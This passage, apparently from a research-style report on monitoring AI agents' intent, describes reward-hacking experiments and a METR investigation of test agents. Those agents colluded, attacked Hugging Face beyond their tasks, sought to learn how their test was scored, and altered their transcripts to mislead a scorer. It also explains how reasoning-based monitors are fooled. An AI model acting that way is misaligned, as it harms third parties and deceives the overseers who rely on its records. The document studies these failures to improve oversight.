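They trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. The first task set a word limit but rewarded longer answers. The second required a fair comparison of two answers but rewarded preferring the one written by Google's Gemini. The third required correct code but rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they also trained versions of the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

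A separate language model, the monitor, then read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the trained model was pursuing a different goal. The monitor's score is the proportion of the wrongly trained models' runs that it flagged, multiplied by the proportion of the correctly trained models' runs that it cleared. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores at most 0.25. Each cell shows how often the wrongly trained model broke its instructions to earn reward, followed by the monitor's score.

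| Model | Word limit | Comparing answers | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.01 | 67%, 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100%, 0.34 | 100%, 0.04 | 61%, 0.24 |
| Nemotron | 100%, 0.31 | 93%, 0.02 | 59%, 0.01 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model broke its instructions. On the word-limit task, the models' reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, but their answers exceeded it. On the coding task, some models' reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful evidence.

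The danger for a belief-tracking monitor is that it will trust innocent-looking reasoning too much. Suppose its designers assume the reader catches 90% of misconduct and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. After one unflagged run, the monitor would lower its belief in O from 0.5 to 0.09. If the reader really catches 18%, the belief should fall only to 0.45. A monitor that repeats this mistake at each step of a run would soon become almost certain that a dishonest agent is honest.

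These results are a reason to doubt monitors that rely on a model's reasoning, not monitoring in general. The monitor in these tests did not see the models' answers, and a word count would have caught every breach of the word limit. The models also gave single answers rather than carrying out long runs with tools, and the researchers chose rewards that would teach the models to misbehave.

Yan and Hewitt also partly remedied this by having a language model infer what the reward actually favoured, then training new models with that description in half of their prompts. The monitor then detected 85% of violations, up from 18%, although the models still broke their instructions in 79% of runs. It also flagged more of the models that had been trained correctly, especially when comparing answers. A monitor's assumed detection rate would therefore have to change after this kind of training too,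 so designers should measure it again whenever they update the agent.

### Motives that nobody listed

A monitor can only infer motives on its list. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated with each other and about 700 joined the attack.

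According to METR, the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers. A designer listing the possible motives of such an agent might have included only completing its task, stealing the answers and damaging the target.

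Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A monitor that assumes a cheating agent is trying to maximise its own score would count this as evidence that the agent isn't cheating. Its belief would then shift toward whichever other motive on its list made the action less improbable, even if that motive was also wrong.

The agents' goals also changed during their runs. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR selected at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. A monitor that assumed fixed goals would have missed such changes, and considering each agent separately would have hidden where an agent's new goal came from.

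METR inferred the agents' motives mainly from their written reasoning, which may omit some of the real causes. The investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, they had far more evidence than a runtime monitor would, and needed six days on OpenAI's premises to reach their conclusions.

### Agents that expect someone to check the record

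In the same incident, agents acted differently because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers. METR thinks this belief was wrong. At least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that were recorded differently from how they had happened. The alterations METR found were all small tests, but it can't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

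A monitor's model therefore has to include the agent's beliefs about the monitor and allow for false observations. In the running example, an agent that makes a firing look like a silence lowers the log-odds by 0.81, because it removes the 0.405 that the firing would have added and the apparent silence subtracts another 0.405. Neither a power posterior nor forgetting can correct a record that consistently favours the agent. The better safeguard is to collect some of the evidence where the agent can't reach it.

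The agents didn't seem to try to alter their chains of thought, and often described their plans there openly. Reading the reasoning would have been useful here, though Yan and Hewitt's results show that it can fail in other cases. A monitor should compare the reasoning with an independent record of actions and treat any conflict as a reason to investigate.

### The remedies have not been tested on intent

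None of the studies discussed so far has tested a power posterior or a robust filter for tracking the intent of a deployed language-model agent. Dixon's tempered filter is the closest in method, but it tracks financial markets. The evidence for using these remedies on agents comes from mathematics, simulations and other fields, so their benefit here is unknown.

Researchers could test these monitors on agents whose misconduct they can verify. Vaid's experiments record whether each agent cheated, and Yan and Hewitt know which reward each model received. Researchers could apply an ordinary filter, a tempered one and a robust one to the same runs and compare how well each filter's probabilities match the known outcomes. They should fit the filters on one group of models and tasks and test them on another, because a filter that works only on familiar agents would not solve the problem of a wrong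 model. Such a test would cover only the kinds of misconduct that researchers know how to produce.
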